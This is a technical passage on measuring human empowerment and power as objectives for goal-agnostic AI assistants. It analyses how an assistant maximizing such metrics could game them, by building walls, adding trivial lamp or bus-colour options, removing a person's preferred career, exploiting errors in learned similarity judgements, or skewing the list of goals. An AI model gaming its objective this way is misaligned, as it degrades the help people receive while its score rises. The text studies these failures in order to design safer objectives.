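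Designers could also include a reference assistant in the original environment, such as the randomly acting one that Yang and colleagues used. If this assistant had a 1% chance of opening the door at each step, the room would be about 100 steps away on average, and states that differ only in lamps it often switched would stay close together. However, a random assistant would almost never open a door with a long code, so the room behind it would be measured as very far away even if a competent assistant could open the door immediately.

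The environment may also change for reasons unrelated to the assistant, which makes the choice of baseline important. Krakovna and colleagues compared three baselines for side-effect penalties:

- **The starting state.** In a simulated sushi restaurant, agents penalized for reducing reachability took a dish off the conveyor belt to stop a customer from eating it. For travel times, a starting map would go out of date if, say, a flood closed a bridge.
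- **What would have happened if the agent had never acted.** This would register the flood and ignore the assistant's walls. It requires a simulation of a world without the assistant, and the researchers used a perfect model of their gridworlds.
- **What would have happened if the agent had skipped only its latest action.** This worked best for penalties combined with relative reachability. It would fail for travel times, because one step after the assistant builds a wall, the wall is part of the baseline.

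### Using the unassisted person's travel time

Distances could instead reflect how long the person would take alone. Steleac, Sridharan and Abel (2025), in *Inter-Agent Relative Representations for Multi-Agent Option Discovery*, do something similar for teams of agents. They split the joint state into one part per agent, each excluding the other agents, and learn temporal distances on those parts. They want to find coordinated behaviours, including ones that bring agents' states closer together, so they don't test whether one agent would lengthen another's journeys.

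If the person's part of the state contains only their position, all lamp patterns are 0 steps apart. But a raw dinner and a cooked one are also 0 steps apart, so an assistant would get no credit for helping with dinner. To include the dinner, someone has to decide which objects belong to the person's part of the state, much as the x-y prior required engineers to choose coordinates for the ant.

The distance could also reflect how the person moves rather than the shortest possible route. *Outcome-directed Reinforcement Learning by Uncertainty & Temporal Distance-Aware Curriculum Goal Generation* (2023) defines a distance by the number of steps a given policy takes to first reach a goal. By this measure, a flight of stairs would be longer for someone with a bad knee. The upper floor would be infinitely far away for someone who can't climb stairs, so the distance would need a cap for the people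 most likely to need an assistant.

The distance should also account for chance. If a stiff door opens on only 1% of attempts, getting through takes at least 1 step but 100 on average. The distance from Myers and colleagues compares the person's chance of being at a goal later when they start elsewhere with their chance when they start at the goal. With a discount factor of γ = 0.99, the door counts as about 69 steps that always succeed. Contrastive representations like those in ESR can estimate this distance, so it is a practical candidate. But estimates from current behaviour would include the effects of whatever the assistant is doing to the door.

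A person walking alone still has to go around any walls the assistant has built, so the travel time has to be calculated both without the assistant and in the original environment. With a hard cap, this would prevent the assistant from gaining by building walls and would keep every distance finite. The bottles would still count for either one step or the full cap, depending on the direction, and even at the full cap they would count no more than any long walk.

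## Distances based on what people regard as different

Travel time can't separate choices that matter from choices that don't. One alternative is to base distance on human judgement, so that two outcomes are far apart when people regard them as very different. Economists debated a similar idea when they tried to measure freedom of choice, and several skill-discovery methods now use human feedback or a language model's descriptions. No published work appears to have trained an assistant on such a distance, so the calculations about assistants below are derivations.

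### Freedom as a number of options

Pattanaik and Xu (1990) looked for a way to rank menus, meaning sets of available options, by how much freedom of choice they offer. They proposed three axioms, which Foster (2010), in *Freedom, Opportunity and Wellbeing*, examines in detail:

1. All menus with only one option offer the same freedom (anonymity).
2. Adding a second option to a menu of one increases freedom (strict monotonicity).
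3. Adding the same new option to two menus, or removing a shared option from both, doesn't change how they rank (independence).

The only ranking that satisfies all three axioms orders menus by their number of options. Under these axioms, a choice between medicine and poison offers exactly as much freedom as a choice between a blue lamp and a green lamp. By the first axiom, medicine alone ties with the blue lamp alone. Adding poison to both menus keeps them tied, so "medicine or poison" ties with "blue lamp or poison". Poison alone also ties with the green lamp alone, so adding the blue lamp to both makes "blue lamp or poison" tie with "blue lamp or green lamp". By the same reasoning, all menus of equal size tie, and the second axiom ranks larger menus above smaller ones.

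Pattanaik and Xu themselves called this counting principle naive. In a deterministic world, empowerment gives the same ranking, because it is the logarithm of the number of distinguishable outcomes. Anyone who uses empowerment to measure freedom in such a world therefore accepts the three axioms.

Foster weakened the axioms to find out which one matters most. If adding a second option only has to avoid reducing freedom, a ranking that treats all menus as equal also becomes possible. If the third axiom covers only additions and not removals, a ranking that counts options up to a fixed cap becomes possible too. None of these rankings considers what the options are, which Foster attributes mainly to anonymity.

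The economist Amartya Sen objected to counting options because freedom depends on their value. If we only count options, a person with three awful ones has as much freedom as a person with three excellent ones. Sen's own approach, as Foster describes it, focuses on people's real freedom to live in ways they value and have reason to value.

Counting options has another problem, which arises even when all the options are good. If a person can already take a red bus, an otherwise identical blue bus adds very little.

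### Counting only options that differ

In *On diversity and freedom of choice* (2000), Pattanaik and Xu propose a rule for ranking menus that accounts for similar options. The rule starts with a yes-or-no judgement of whether each pair of options is similar. It then divides each menu into as few groups as possible, with all the options in a group similar to one another, and ranks menus by the number of groups.

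Bossert, Pattanaik and Xu (2002), in *Similarity of Options and the Measurement of Diversity*, illustrate the idea with a new left-wing party. It joins a centrist party and four similar right-wing parties in one country, and a centrist party and four similar left-wing parties in another. Both countries then have six parties, but the rule counts three groups in the first and two in the second.

This rule satisfies anonymity but violates the other two axioms. A menu with only a red bus ties with a menu with only a train, but adding a blue bus to each creates a second group only on the menu with the train.

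The rule would also handle the 10-metre corridor described earlier, where a person can reach 1,001 points spaced 1 cm apart. If points within 1 m of each other count as similar, the corridor contains 10 groups. An assistant that blocked everything except the two ends would reduce the number of groups to 2, but would raise its score on AvE's variance proxy.

A yes-or-no judgement can't express degrees of difference. In 1992, Martin Weitzman proposed a measure that uses the distances themselves. Options join the menu one at a time, and the score is the sum of each new option's distance from the nearest one already included, in whichever order gives the largest total. The full corridor scores 59.3 m and the two ends alone score 10 m. But a thousand lamp patterns, each 1 cm from every other option, would still add 10 m to the score, as much as a second location 10 m away.

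In 2002, Klaus Nehring and Clemens Puppe proposed another approach: adding up the values of the attributes that at least one option has. Ten blue buses then count "blue" and "bus" only once each. Choosing the attributes and their values is difficult. In a later review, *Diversity*, Nehring and Puppe ask how to measure the diversity of rainforest species, national cultures and car ranges, each of which would need a different list of attributes.

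### An effective number of outcomes

Tom Leinster and Christina Cobbold published a measure for ecology in 2012 that is closer to the mathematics of empowerment. It gives an effective number of species, which takes account of both how common each species is and how similar the species are. Applied to outcomes, one version of it is

$$D = 2^{-\sum_i p_i \log_2 (Zp)_i}, \qquad (Zp)_i = \sum_j Z_{ij}\,p_j$$

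Here $p_i$ is the probability of outcome *i*, and $Z_{ij}$ is the similarity between outcomes *i* and *j*, from 0 (completely different) to 1 (identical). The quantity $(Zp)_i$ is the average similarity between outcome *i* and an outcome drawn at random.

Suppose there are ten equally likely outcomes and every pair has a similarity of 0.99. Each outcome's average similarity is 0.1 × 1 + 0.9 × 0.99, or 0.991, so the effective number is 1/0.991, or about 1.01. If every pair has a similarity of 0, the average is 0.1 and the effective number is 10.

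Adding outcomes barely increases $D$ if they are all alike. If every pair has a similarity of 0.99, a million equally likely outcomes count as only 1.01 outcomes. When different outcomes have zero similarity, $\log_2 D$ is the ordinary entropy, which equals the mutual information in a deterministic world.

The table applies the measures to examples from earlier sections. Trivially different outcomes have a similarity of 0.99, which puts them in the same group, and all other pairs have a similarity of 0.

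| Equally likely outcomes | Number | Groups | Effective number | $\log_2$ of effective number |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Five lamp patterns | 5 | 1 | 1.01 | 0.01 bits |
| Five cells after clearing the boxes | 5 | 5 | 5 | 2.32 bits |
| Programs with 20 possible names and 2 possible algorithms | 40 | 2 | 2.02 | 1.01 bits |

An assistant that maximized the last column would clear the boxes rather than operate the lamps. It would also no longer rank the variable name above the algorithm, because the name adds about 0.01 bits instead of 4.32.

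All of this depends on having the right similarities. Bossert and colleagues suggest taking them from objective judgement or social norms rather than from each person's own opinion. They also distinguish judgements that only rank differences from judgements that measure them on a scale where one difference can be twice another. Metric-aware objectives need the second kind because they average or add distances. People may find it much easier to say whether two outcomes are similar than to say that one difference is 2.5 times another.

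### Four attempts in skill discovery

*Language Guided Skill Discovery* (LGSD; Rho, Li and colleagues, 2024) bases distances on a language model's descriptions. *Human-Aligned Skill Discovery* (HaSD; Hussonnois, Karimpanal and Rana, 2025) adds people's preferences to an existing distance-based objective. *Leveraging Human Feedback for Semantically-Relevant Skill Discovery* (SRSD; Hussonnois, Karimpanal and Rana, 2026) uses category labels. *Focused Skill Discovery* (Colaço Carr, Sun and Allen, 2025) has each skill change one chosen part of the state and leave the rest unchanged.

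| Method | Test environments | Main source of feedback | Feedback from real people |
|---|---|---|---|
| LGSD | simulated Ant and robot arm | descriptions by GPT-4 Turbo | none |
| HaSD | 2D room; five simulated robots in two other rooms | ten rounds of 128 simulated comparisons (2D) or 280 (robots) | 1,400 comparisons by the authors, 2D only |
| SRSD | 2D room; four simulated robots | 1,400 simulated labels | 400 labels by the authors, 2D only |
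| Focused Skill Discovery | three gridworlds | none | none |

Simulated feedback comes from a formula that stands in for a person. Real people gave feedback only in small 2D tests, and those people were all authors of the papers.

### Distances between descriptions

LGSD uses the same reward as LSD and METRA but a different distance. A program first writes the robot's state as text. GPT-4 Turbo then describes that state according to the user's prompt, and a text encoder turns the description into a vector. The distance between two states is

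$$d_{\text{lang}}(s,s') = 1 - \cos\big(e(s), e(s')\big)$$

where $e(s)$ is the vector for the description of state *s*. If the robot changes its pose but the description stays the same, the distance is 0, so the movement earns no reward.

In the main test, a robot arm started as far as possible from a cube. The researchers sampled 200 skills after training. LGSD's skills moved the cube 0.5 m on average, five times as far as the next-best method's. LSD, CSD and METRA also produced some skills that moved the cube, while DIAYN and DADS produced none.

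Much of this advantage may come from the prompt, which instructed the model to report the distance between the gripper and the cube until the cube moved, and only the cube's x-y position after that. The other methods received all 16 numbers in the state with no indication of which ones mattered. A few lines of code could have made the same selection, as engineers do with the x-y workaround.

Another demonstration relied more on the model's general knowledge. The robot had four objects in front of it, and its skills moved only the edible ones, a banana and a tin of meat. The user had still chosen which category mattered. Rho and colleagues didn't compare the distances with human ratings, so their results don't show whether the model judges differences the way people do.

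### Labels as groups

In SRSD, a person watches a short stretch of behaviour and either names its category, such as running or jumping, or marks it as irrelevant. A classifier learns from these labels. Each skill code specifies one of the relevant categories, and the agent earns a reward when the classifier recognizes that category in its behaviour. Two further rewards encourage distinguishable skills and exploration.

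The labels resemble Pattanaik and Xu's groups, because two kinds of running share a label while running and jumping don't. But SRSD doesn't turn the labels into a distance. Its reward for distinguishable skills still applies within each category, so slightly different ways of running can score well. If an assistant counted only the category of each outcome, four categories would limit a person's empowerment to 2 bits, however many variations each contained.

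Hussonnois and colleagues argue that labels become more efficient than preferences as the number of categories grows. Suppose half of all behaviour is irrelevant and the rest falls evenly into 16 categories. By their formulas, a label has a 50% chance of being informative about a relevant category, while a comparison meant to teach one particular category has only a 3% chance of being informative about it.

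They tested this in a 2D room where the relevant categories were sectors of the floor. Skills trained on preferences covered the sectors much less reliably once there were four or more, while skills trained on labels still covered them fairly evenly with up to 16.

On the four simulated robots, SRSD generally did better than the other methods on later tasks. Its lead over HaSD was statistically significant only after the researchers fine-tuned the skills on each task. The simulated labels came from the reward functions for those same tasks, which gave SRSD a large advantage over methods that used no feedback. HaSD is the fairer comparison because it also received feedback.

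### Preferences measure something else

HaSD uses LSD's distance and adds a second reward:

$$r = \alpha\, r_{\text{preference}} + (\phi(s')-\phi(s))^\top z$$

A model learns the preference reward by predicting which of two short paths the person would choose. The weight α, set to 0.2 in most experiments, determines how much these preferences count relative to distance travelled.

In the 2D room, the simulated person preferred paths that went far while avoiding four hazardous areas. Hussonnois and colleagues then trained a controller to combine the skills to reach random goals, without telling it about the hazards. With HaSD's skills, the controller reached 98.5% of goals with an average hazard cost of 6.7, compared with 99.5% and 12.0 with LSD's skills. The preferences therefore reduced the hazard cost by about 44% and the success rate by one percentage point.

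This is good evidence that preferences can steer skills away from harm, but preferences don't show which outcomes people regard as different. A person may like Paris and Rome equally and still regard them as very different, and may have no preference between two variable names because the difference is trivial. Both pairs get equal scores, so the method can't use the scores to tell a large difference from a trivial one.

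HaSD's designers still had to choose the distance. In one robot environment, readings from a distance sensor kept LSD from learning varied movements, so the researchers hid those readings from the network that computes the representation.

### Choosing what may change

Focused Skill Discovery starts with a state that designers have divided into variables, such as the agent's position and whether it has picked up each tool. Each skill gets a target variable. The reward encourages the skill to change that variable and subtracts a penalty if any of the others differ at the end. The designers set the strength of the penalty, and the method scales the penalty by each variable's range.

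Colaço Carr and colleagues applied this to VIC (the variational method from 2016), DIAYN and LSD, with 16 skills each. In a gridworld with four rooms and four tools, they measured how many states the agent could reach by running several skills in a row. Focusing the skills increased this number by a factor of 5.3 for VIC, 2.7 for DIAYN and 3.0 for LSD.

In another gridworld, the agent had to fetch treasure from a patch of mud and leave fewer than five muddy cells. Only agents with focused skills succeeded, and even they failed without the side-effect penalty.

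The paper also explains why penalizing mutual information wouldn't prevent all side effects. An earlier method minimizes the mutual information between a skill's code and the variables the skill isn't supposed to affect. A robot arm could achieve this by knocking over a cup of coffee during every skill, because the spill would then carry no information about which skill was running.

Such a penalty might still help discourage an assistant from creating trivial options. Subtracting the information that lamps carry about the person's actions would remove the reward for using them as signals, but it wouldn't stop the assistant from leaving every lamp on all night. In either case, someone has to list the lamps among the variables that don't matter. If the designers gave each lamp its own skill instead, focused skill discovery would learn to switch them all.

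### Would the distance carry over to an assistant?

LGSD's distance could replace travel time in an assistant's objective, but because of how LGSD enforces it, building walls would again increase the distance between places. Like METRA, LGSD limits the representation only over single steps, so the distance between two states is the smallest total change in description along any path between them. In the earlier room with four spots, suppose each step changes the description by 0.01 and the north and east spots are 0.1 apart. If the assistant builds walls that double the walk between them, the distance also doubles, to 0.2.

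Comparing descriptions of the final outcomes directly would avoid this, because walls don't change what it means to be at the north or east spot. The assistant's score could be the average judged difference between the results of two independent choices. To calculate it, the assistant would have to predict what would have happened if the person had chosen differently.

Using human judgements also weakens the claim that the assistant is goal-agnostic. A rule that treats lamp patterns as nearly the same assumes that people generally don't care which lamp is lit. But a distance that is the same for everyone gives very little information about one person's goal, and the assistant can still work without trying to infer that goal. For example, if a person is equally likely to want any of four rooms, there are 2 bits of uncertainty about their goal, and knowing that people regard the rooms as very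 different doesn't reduce it.

A shared distance will sometimes be wrong for individuals. Most people regard two shades of white as nearly the same, but a painter may not. An assistant that ignored the difference would stop giving the painter a choice they care about.

The designers could fit a separate distance to each person, but that would reveal more about what the person wants. For example, someone who judges beef and pork to be extremely different as meals may follow a dietary rule. Fitting the distance more closely to one person's concerns therefore brings the method closer to the goal inference it was meant to avoid. A reasonable compromise would be to start with a shared distance and let people mark particular differences as important.

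### Difference and value

Even a perfect measure of how different options are wouldn't measure how good they are. A choice between losing a home to fire and losing it to a flood could score highly because the two disasters are different. In economics, Bossert and colleagues likewise treat diversity as one consideration in judging a menu of options, and they state that more diversity isn't always better.

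Foster describes a graduate, Jill, who wants to be a civil engineer but whose society has removed that option. Suppose an assistant controls which careers are open to her. If engineering is available, she always chooses it, so her choice is predictable and the mutual information and the metric-aware score are both 0. If the assistant blocks engineering and Jill is equally likely to choose teaching or nursing, the mutual information rises to 1 bit and the metric-aware score to half the judged difference between the two careers.

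An assistant that maximizes either score would therefore have a reason to take away Jill's favourite option. Basing the distances on human judgements doesn't solve this, and it favours leaving Jill with alternatives that are as different as possible. If teaching and nursing are 2 units apart, the choice between them scores 1. If Jill were equally torn between prison and exile, and these were 10 units apart, the choice would score 5.

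The original definition of empowerment wouldn't reward this removal, because it counts options whether or not the person uses them. Three careers would give $\log_2 3$, or 1.58 bits, and two would give 1 bit. But this definition would also count lamps that Jill never uses.

Foster discusses several ways to include value. One ranks menus by their best option and ignores the rest. Under another, freedom increases only when both the number of options and the value of the best one increase. A version for assistants could require that the judged variety of a person's options increase without the best option getting worse. This would protect Jill's engineering career, but the assistant would have to know that engineering was her best option, or at least consider that it might be. One way to account for that possibility is to assign weights to the goals a person could have.

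Designers could separate rewards, as HaSD does, using one model for how different outcomes are and another for harms that almost everyone wants to avoid, such as poisoning. The second model would discourage the assistant from offering terrible options for the sake of variety, but it wouldn't protect choices such as Jill's, where people want different things.

### Exploiting errors in the judgements

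A learned distance is only an estimate of what people regard as different, so an assistant that maximizes it could exploit its errors. None of the four papers tests whether optimizing against the learned judgements for longer eventually produces worse skills by people's own standards, but they give some indication of how accurate the judgements were. With only 40 simulated comparisons, HaSD's skills were about as well aligned with the preferences as those of LSD, which used no comparisons. When the SRSD researchers labelled behaviour themselves, they disagreed with the simulated labels 30% of the time. For example, they often accepted paths that ended just outside a target area.

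The resulting skills still looked similar to those trained on simulated labels. In separate tests, random errors in 10% of the labels did little damage, while error rates above 50% made the skills much worse before fine-tuning. But random errors are a mild test, because an optimizer selects for errors that increase its objective.

Suppose an assistant can create many kinds of trivial trace, all with a true distance of 0, and the learned distance has independent, normally distributed errors with a standard deviation of 0.1. The largest error will average about 0.15 among 10 kinds of trace and about 0.32 among 1,000. If a useful change has a learned distance of 0.25, the assistant will usually prefer it to the trivial traces when there are 10 kinds, but not when there are 1,000. A more capable assistant that can create more kinds of trace could therefore do worse with the same learned distance,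 even though the judgements are equally accurate.

An assistant could easily find some of the errors in these distances. If the distance comes from written descriptions, the assistant could put a different sign in each of two identical rooms. If it comes from people's judgements of pictures, the assistant could paint the rooms different colours. As with the lamps, the assistant would gain from this only if the person's actions determined which sign or colour appeared.

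Small differences can also add up, even when each individual judgement is correct. In the table above, one row of five lamps gave about 0.01 bits. Suppose the similarity falls by another 1% for each additional row in which two outcomes differ, and each row records a separate random action. Then 87 rows would add 1 bit, as much as a choice between two completely different outcomes. Designers could prevent this by keeping the similarity at 0.99 no matter how many rows differ.

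Asking people again during training would catch some of these problems. SRSD already does this, choosing behaviour that it classifies as relevant for people to label. When behaviour was chosen at random, only 2% of the labels in one environment went to relevant behaviour. With SRSD's selection, more than half did in every environment.

Designers of an assistant could ask people about pairs of outcomes that the model rates as very different, because the assistant has the strongest reason to exploit those ratings. Each label in SRSD took only about 3 seconds, but the labels were for pictures of paths across a floor. Judging whether two arrangements of someone's home or two versions of a program differ in any way that matters would take much longer.

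## Weighting outcomes by possible human goals

Designers could count an outcome only if it serves a goal people might have, instead of judging how different outcomes are. The assistant can stay goal-agnostic because it considers many possible goals without guessing which one a particular person has. But someone has to decide which goals are possible and how much weight each one gets.

### Empowerment as a floor under reward

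ESR, the method that maximizes effective empowerment, doesn't use a list of goals, but the theory behind it does. *Learning to Assist Humans without Inferring Rewards* assumes that a person chooses actions with probability proportional to $e^{\beta Q}$, where *Q* is the action's long-run reward on a scale from 0 to 1 and β measures how rational the person is. A person with β = 0 acts at random, while one with β = 5 is about 148 times as likely to choose an action worth 1 as an action worth 0.

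The paper's main theorem says that, for a sufficiently long horizon,

$$\sqrt{\mathcal{E}} \;\leq\; \frac{\beta}{e}\,\mathcal{J}$$

where $\mathcal{E}$ is effective empowerment in nats and $\mathcal{J}$ is the person's reward, averaged over the goals they might have. With β = 5 and 1 nat of empowerment, the average reward has to be at least *e*/5, or 0.54.

The proof's first step takes the horizon to infinity. The person's reward function is then the only remaining connection between an action and the far-off state, so the action can't reveal more about that state than about the reward function.

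The next step is to bound how much an action can reveal about the reward function. Someone who isn't perfectly rational sometimes chooses worse actions, which makes their goal harder to infer. The paper proves that one choice reveals at most $(\beta/e)^2$ nats of information about the goal, or 3.38 nats for β = 5.

To include the reward, the paper replaces this limit with $(\beta\mathcal{J}/e)^2$ without justifying the change, and the resulting inequality can fail. Suppose a person presses one of two buttons, one worth 1 and the other worth 0, and each is equally likely to be the good one. With β = 1, they press the good button 73% of the time. Their choice gives 0.111 nats of information about which button is good, but the limit is 0.072. The inequality also fails when ten buttons lead to ten permanent states and the rewards follow the distribution the paper assumes. In that case, the choice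 gives about 0.0045 nats, and the limit is 0.0016.

The proven part supports a weaker guarantee. If the action of a person with β = 5 carries 1 nat of information about their goal, the root-mean-square gap in value between their best and worst actions, taken over possible goals, must be at least 0.54. The choice therefore matters to the person, but they might still be choosing between a bad outcome and a worse one.

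### When every state is equally likely to be the goal

The theorem assumes uniformly spread rewards, which in effect means dividing a total reward of 1 at random among all the states, without favouring any of them.

Suppose a home has ten rooms and a panel of five on-off lamps, and the state records which room the person is in and which lamps are lit. If each of the 320 states is assumed equally likely to be the person's favourite, identifying the favourite takes 8.32 bits, 3.32 for the room and 5 for the lamps. The assumption therefore describes someone whose wishes are mostly about lamps, and adding more lamps would make this worse.

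It also makes the guaranteed reward very small in large worlds. With the total spread over 320 states, a person who spent all their time in their favourite state would receive about 0.02 on average (ignoring a constant that the paper subtracts). An average of 0.54 is possible only with three states or fewer.

The paper acknowledges that the argument would need a correction term for most other distributions, to favour states that people are more likely to want, but it doesn't give a formula for the term. Calculating it would require an estimate of what people tend to want, which is the same information needed to recognize a trivial option.

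### What a lower bound promises

Even if the theorem held as stated, an assistant could increase empowerment while reducing reward. Raising empowerment from 0.25 to 1 nat would raise the guaranteed minimum reward from 0.27 to 0.54, but the actual reward could fall from 0.9 to 0.6. The guarantee also applies only to the average across possible goals, so people with some goals could do much worse.

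The theorem's assumptions matter more when optimization is strong. An assistant that searches widely for ways to raise empowerment will also find ways that the theorem doesn't cover, such as the permanent lamps described earlier. Its empowerment score can then keep rising while the person's reward stays at 0.

Conversely, Ruiz-Serra and colleagues prove that if a person can reliably attain each of their possible goals, the outcome must carry a lot of information about which goal they were pursuing. With two goals, each attained 90% of the time, it carries at least 0.53 bits. The reverse doesn't hold, because swapping the two results leaves the information unchanged but makes the person usually miss their goal. They conclude that an objective has to measure goal attainment itself to guarantee that people keep their power.

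### Power as a sum over attainable goals

Heitzig and Potham propose such an objective. Their metric starts with a list of possible goals, each represented by the set of states in which it is met. For each goal *g*, the capability $C_g$ is the discounted probability that the person would reach it if they tried. The person's power, in bits, is

$$I = \log_2 \sum_{g} C_g^{\,\zeta}$$

The exponent ζ is greater than 1, which favors a few reliable options over many unreliable ones. With ζ = 2, two goals that the person can reach with certainty give 1 bit, while four goals with a 50% chance each give 0 bits.

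The formula follows from seven axioms. Power must not depend on how the goals are labelled. It must rise continuously with each capability, and a goal that is equally attainable in two situations must not affect which one ranks higher. Adding an unreachable goal must change nothing. Shifting capability from a less attainable goal to a more attainable one must increase power, and delaying every goal equally must not change how situations rank. Finally, power over two unrelated parts of life must equal the sum of the power over each.

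If a person can reach *k* goals with certainty, their power is $\log_2 k$. Pattanaik and Xu derived the same counting rule for menus, but with options instead of goals. Both rules have the drawback of counting every item equally, so lighting a blue lamp counts as much as recovering from an illness if both are on the list of goals.

The list therefore determines whether the metric solves the problem of the boxed-in person and the five lamps. The table shows the person's power over the next step with ζ = 2 and no discounting, assuming 20% of moves still go wrong after the assistant clears the boxes.

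| Possible goals | Lamps only | Boxes cleared only | Both |
|---|---|---|---|
| Being in a particular cell | 0 bits | 1.68 bits | 1.68 bits |
| A particular cell with a particular lamp lit | 2.32 bits | 1.68 bits | 1.70 bits |

If the goals are about cells, the lamps are worth nothing and the assistant should clear the boxes. If each combination of cell and lamp is a separate goal, the lamps score higher. The assistant would then have a reason to leave the boxes in place, because unreliable moves make exact combinations harder to achieve. By contrast, mutual information gave the same score to using the lamps alone as to using the lamps and clearing the boxes.

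### How the metric relates to channel capacity

Heitzig and Potham prove that their power metric is never smaller than channel capacity when the person makes a single choice and always picks the best action, every outcome is its own goal, and ζ = 1. For example, if each of two actions has its intended effect 90% of the time, the capacity is 0.53 bits and the power is $\log_2 1.8$, or 0.85 bits.

For larger ζ, we compare power with a version of capacity that subtracts ζ − 1 times the uncertainty remaining once the action is known. In the example with ζ = 2, this version is 0.06 bits and the power is 0.70 bits. Heitzig and Potham conjecture that similar results hold for longer sequences of choices.

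The result means that making every outcome a goal would bring back the problem of trivial options. If trivial outcomes raise the channel capacity, power must be at least as high as that raised capacity when ζ = 1.

### How many options to offer

An assistant that maximizes channel capacity should offer as many options as possible. Heitzig and Potham show that their metric favours a limited menu, because people make more mistakes when they have more to choose from. Suppose a person has β as above, and each of *k* options fulfils a different goal. They pick the option they want with probability $e^\beta/(e^\beta + k - 1)$, so their power is

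$$I = \log_2 k + \zeta \log_2 \frac{e^\beta}{e^\beta + k - 1}$$

This is highest at $k = (e^\beta - 1)/(\zeta - 1)$. For β = 3 and ζ = 2, the best number of options is about 19.

| Options | Chance of picking the one they want | Power |
|---|---|---|
| 3 | 91% | 1.31 bits |
| 19 | 53% | 2.40 bits |
| 100 | 17% | 1.51 bits |

The formula limits the number of options without considering what they are, so 19 lamp colours score the same as 19 careers.

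With a good list of goals, the metric penalizes trivial options, but it can reward them if the list includes trivial goals. Suppose an assistant can offer only three useful options and adds 16 lamp colours to reach the recommended 19. If each colour is on the list, the person's power rises from 1.31 to 2.40 bits, although their chance of getting the useful option they want falls from 91% to 53%. If only the three useful goals are on the list, adding the colours lowers the score to −0.26 bits, because they cause mistakes without serving any goal.

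### Splitting one goal into a hundred

The way designers divide goals matters as much as which goals they include. If a person can reach two goals for certain, such as getting to work and staying at home, their power is 1 bit. If the designers split "getting to work" into 100 goals, one for each colour of bus, and the person can choose any colour, they have 101 attainable goals. Their power rises to $\log_2 101$, or 6.66 bits, although nothing useful has changed.

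One remedy is to weight each goal and split a goal's weight among its variants. Staying at home keeps a weight of 1 and each of the 100 bus colours gets 0.01, so the total is still 2 and the score is still 1 bit.

This prevents the inflated count but doesn't make the colours irrelevant. Suppose the bus always comes, but in a random colour, so that the person has a 1% chance of getting any particular one. With ζ = 2, the three ways of listing the goals give these scores:

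| How the goals are listed | Person chooses the colour | Colour is random |
|---|---|---|
| Two broad goals | 1 bit | 1 bit |
| 101 goals with equal weight | 6.66 bits | 0.01 bits |
| 101 goals, with the variants sharing one weight | 1 bit | 0.00 bits |

With shared weights, an assistant could still gain a full bit by letting the person choose the bus's colour, because a bus of the wrong colour counts under the metric as a complete failure to get to work. Only using the two broad goals removes this incentive. Designers so have to merge variants that people don't distinguish, or give partial credit for similar ones, as the similarity measures in the previous section do.

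Splitting also distorts the value of real help. If the person can choose the colour and the assistant makes a third useful goal attainable, such as visiting a friend, their power rises by 0.58 bits with two broad goals or shared weights, but by only 0.01 bits with 101 equal goals.

### Choosing the goals and the level of detail

Heitzig and Potham recognize this problem. They warn that a list of goals can be misspecified or manipulated, for instance because some goals come in many more variations than others. The choice of goals and the level of detail in the assistant's world model could also lead to "wishful thinking", where the assistant relies on a convenient but inaccurate model. They call for independent testing of the whole approach.

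They also consider making every state a possible goal instead of using a separate list. This leaves the designers less to manipulate, but it makes the score depend on how finely the model divides the world. If an engineer adds five independent lamps that the person can switch at will, each old state becomes 32 new ones and the person can gain up to 5 bits. An earlier version of the work, *Model-Based Soft Maximization of Suitable Metrics of Long-Term Human Power*, had rejected single-state goals as too specific and noted that they work poorly when the model becomes more detailed.

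They hope instead to derive the list from what large language models have learned about the goals people generally have. Much like a shared distance between outcomes, this would require statistics about people in general but not about the individual. But how often a goal appears in text would be a poor guide to its weight, since people may write about paint colours more often than about being able to breathe.

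If an assistant can influence the list of goals, it could choose ones that are easy to satisfy. Ruiz-Serra and colleagues say that a robot maximizing this kind of power can game the choice of goals. They are studying this failure and a possible repair in a companion manuscript.

### Maximizing softly

Heitzig and Potham expect their metric to miss some important aspects of power, which full maximization could drive to undesirable extremes. They therefore propose soft maximization, where the assistant is more likely to choose higher-scoring actions but doesn't always choose the highest-scoring one. It chooses each action with probability proportional to $2^{\beta_r Q}$, where *Q* is the action's score in bits and $\beta_r$ sets how strongly the assistant maximizes.

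The protection depends on the size of the error. With $\beta_r = 5$, an action that scores 0.1 bits too high is only 1.4 times as likely as it should be. Splitting the bus goal adds 5.66 bits. In the simplest case, with one person, one remaining step and the metric's other parameters set to 1, an error of that size makes an action about 330 million times as likely as it should be. Lowering $\beta_r$ to 1 reduces the factor to about 50, but it also makes the assistant much less likely to choose real improvements.

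Another weakness of soft maximization is that it doesn't help when many trivial options score as high as a useful one. If one action clears a path and 1,000 others each create a different pattern of lamps, all with the same score, the assistant will choose a lamp pattern 99.9% of the time. A full maximizer that broke ties at random would do the same.

Heitzig and Potham also suggest using power as a constraint, so that the assistant pursues another task but must not let long-term human power decline. Once it met the constraint, it would gain nothing by adding lamps. However, if lamps were on the list of goals, the assistant could remove a useful option and add lamps to make up the difference.

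### Learning which goals matter

Heitzig and Potham propose replacing the plain sum over goals with an average weighted by a probability distribution that changes as the assistant learns about the person. Designers could then adjust how quickly the assistant learns and forgets, to place it anywhere between one that only empowers the person and one that infers their goal and helps them reach it.

Jill, the graduate in the previous section, wanted to be an engineer. If engineering, teaching and nursing are all attainable and have equal weight, her power is 1.58 bits. Removing engineering lowers it to 1 bit, so the assistant already has a reason to keep that option, whereas maximizing mutual information under her actual behaviour rewarded removing it. Weighting outcomes by her likely goals could strengthen that reason. If the assistant learns that there is a 90% probability that she wants engineering,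 removing it lowers her power by 3.32 bits instead of 0.58.

Learning can also remove protection from a goal. If the assistant wrongly puts the chance that Jill wants engineering at 1%, it loses only 0.01 bits by removing that option. In the AvE gridworld, the same kind of mistake led an assistant that inferred goals to put blocks on top of people's true goals. Forgetting would help by moving the weights back towards a broad distribution, but it would also restore weight to any trivial goals, such as lamps or bus colours, that the designers had left on the list.

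### Estimating power at scale

The only experiment in *Model-Based Soft Maximization of Suitable Metrics of Long-Term Human Power* used a small gridworld in which a locked door separated a person from their goal. The robot didn't know the goal and treated every open cell as a possible one. In all five training runs, it learned to fetch the key, unlock the door and move out of the way. This shows that the metric can produce useful help, but every possible goal was a location, so the experiment couldn't test how the metric handles trivial goals.

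The algorithm first learns how the person would pursue each possible goal, then learns the robot's policy together with the person's resulting capabilities. The researchers expected the first phase to converge reliably but were less sure about the second, because the robot's policy and the person's capabilities depend on each other.

The algorithm draws goals at random during training, so it can estimate the sum without evaluating every goal each time. If designers split a goal into variants without adjusting the weights, those variants will also dominate the samples. In the bus example, an average of 100 in every 101 goals drawn would concern the colour of the bus.

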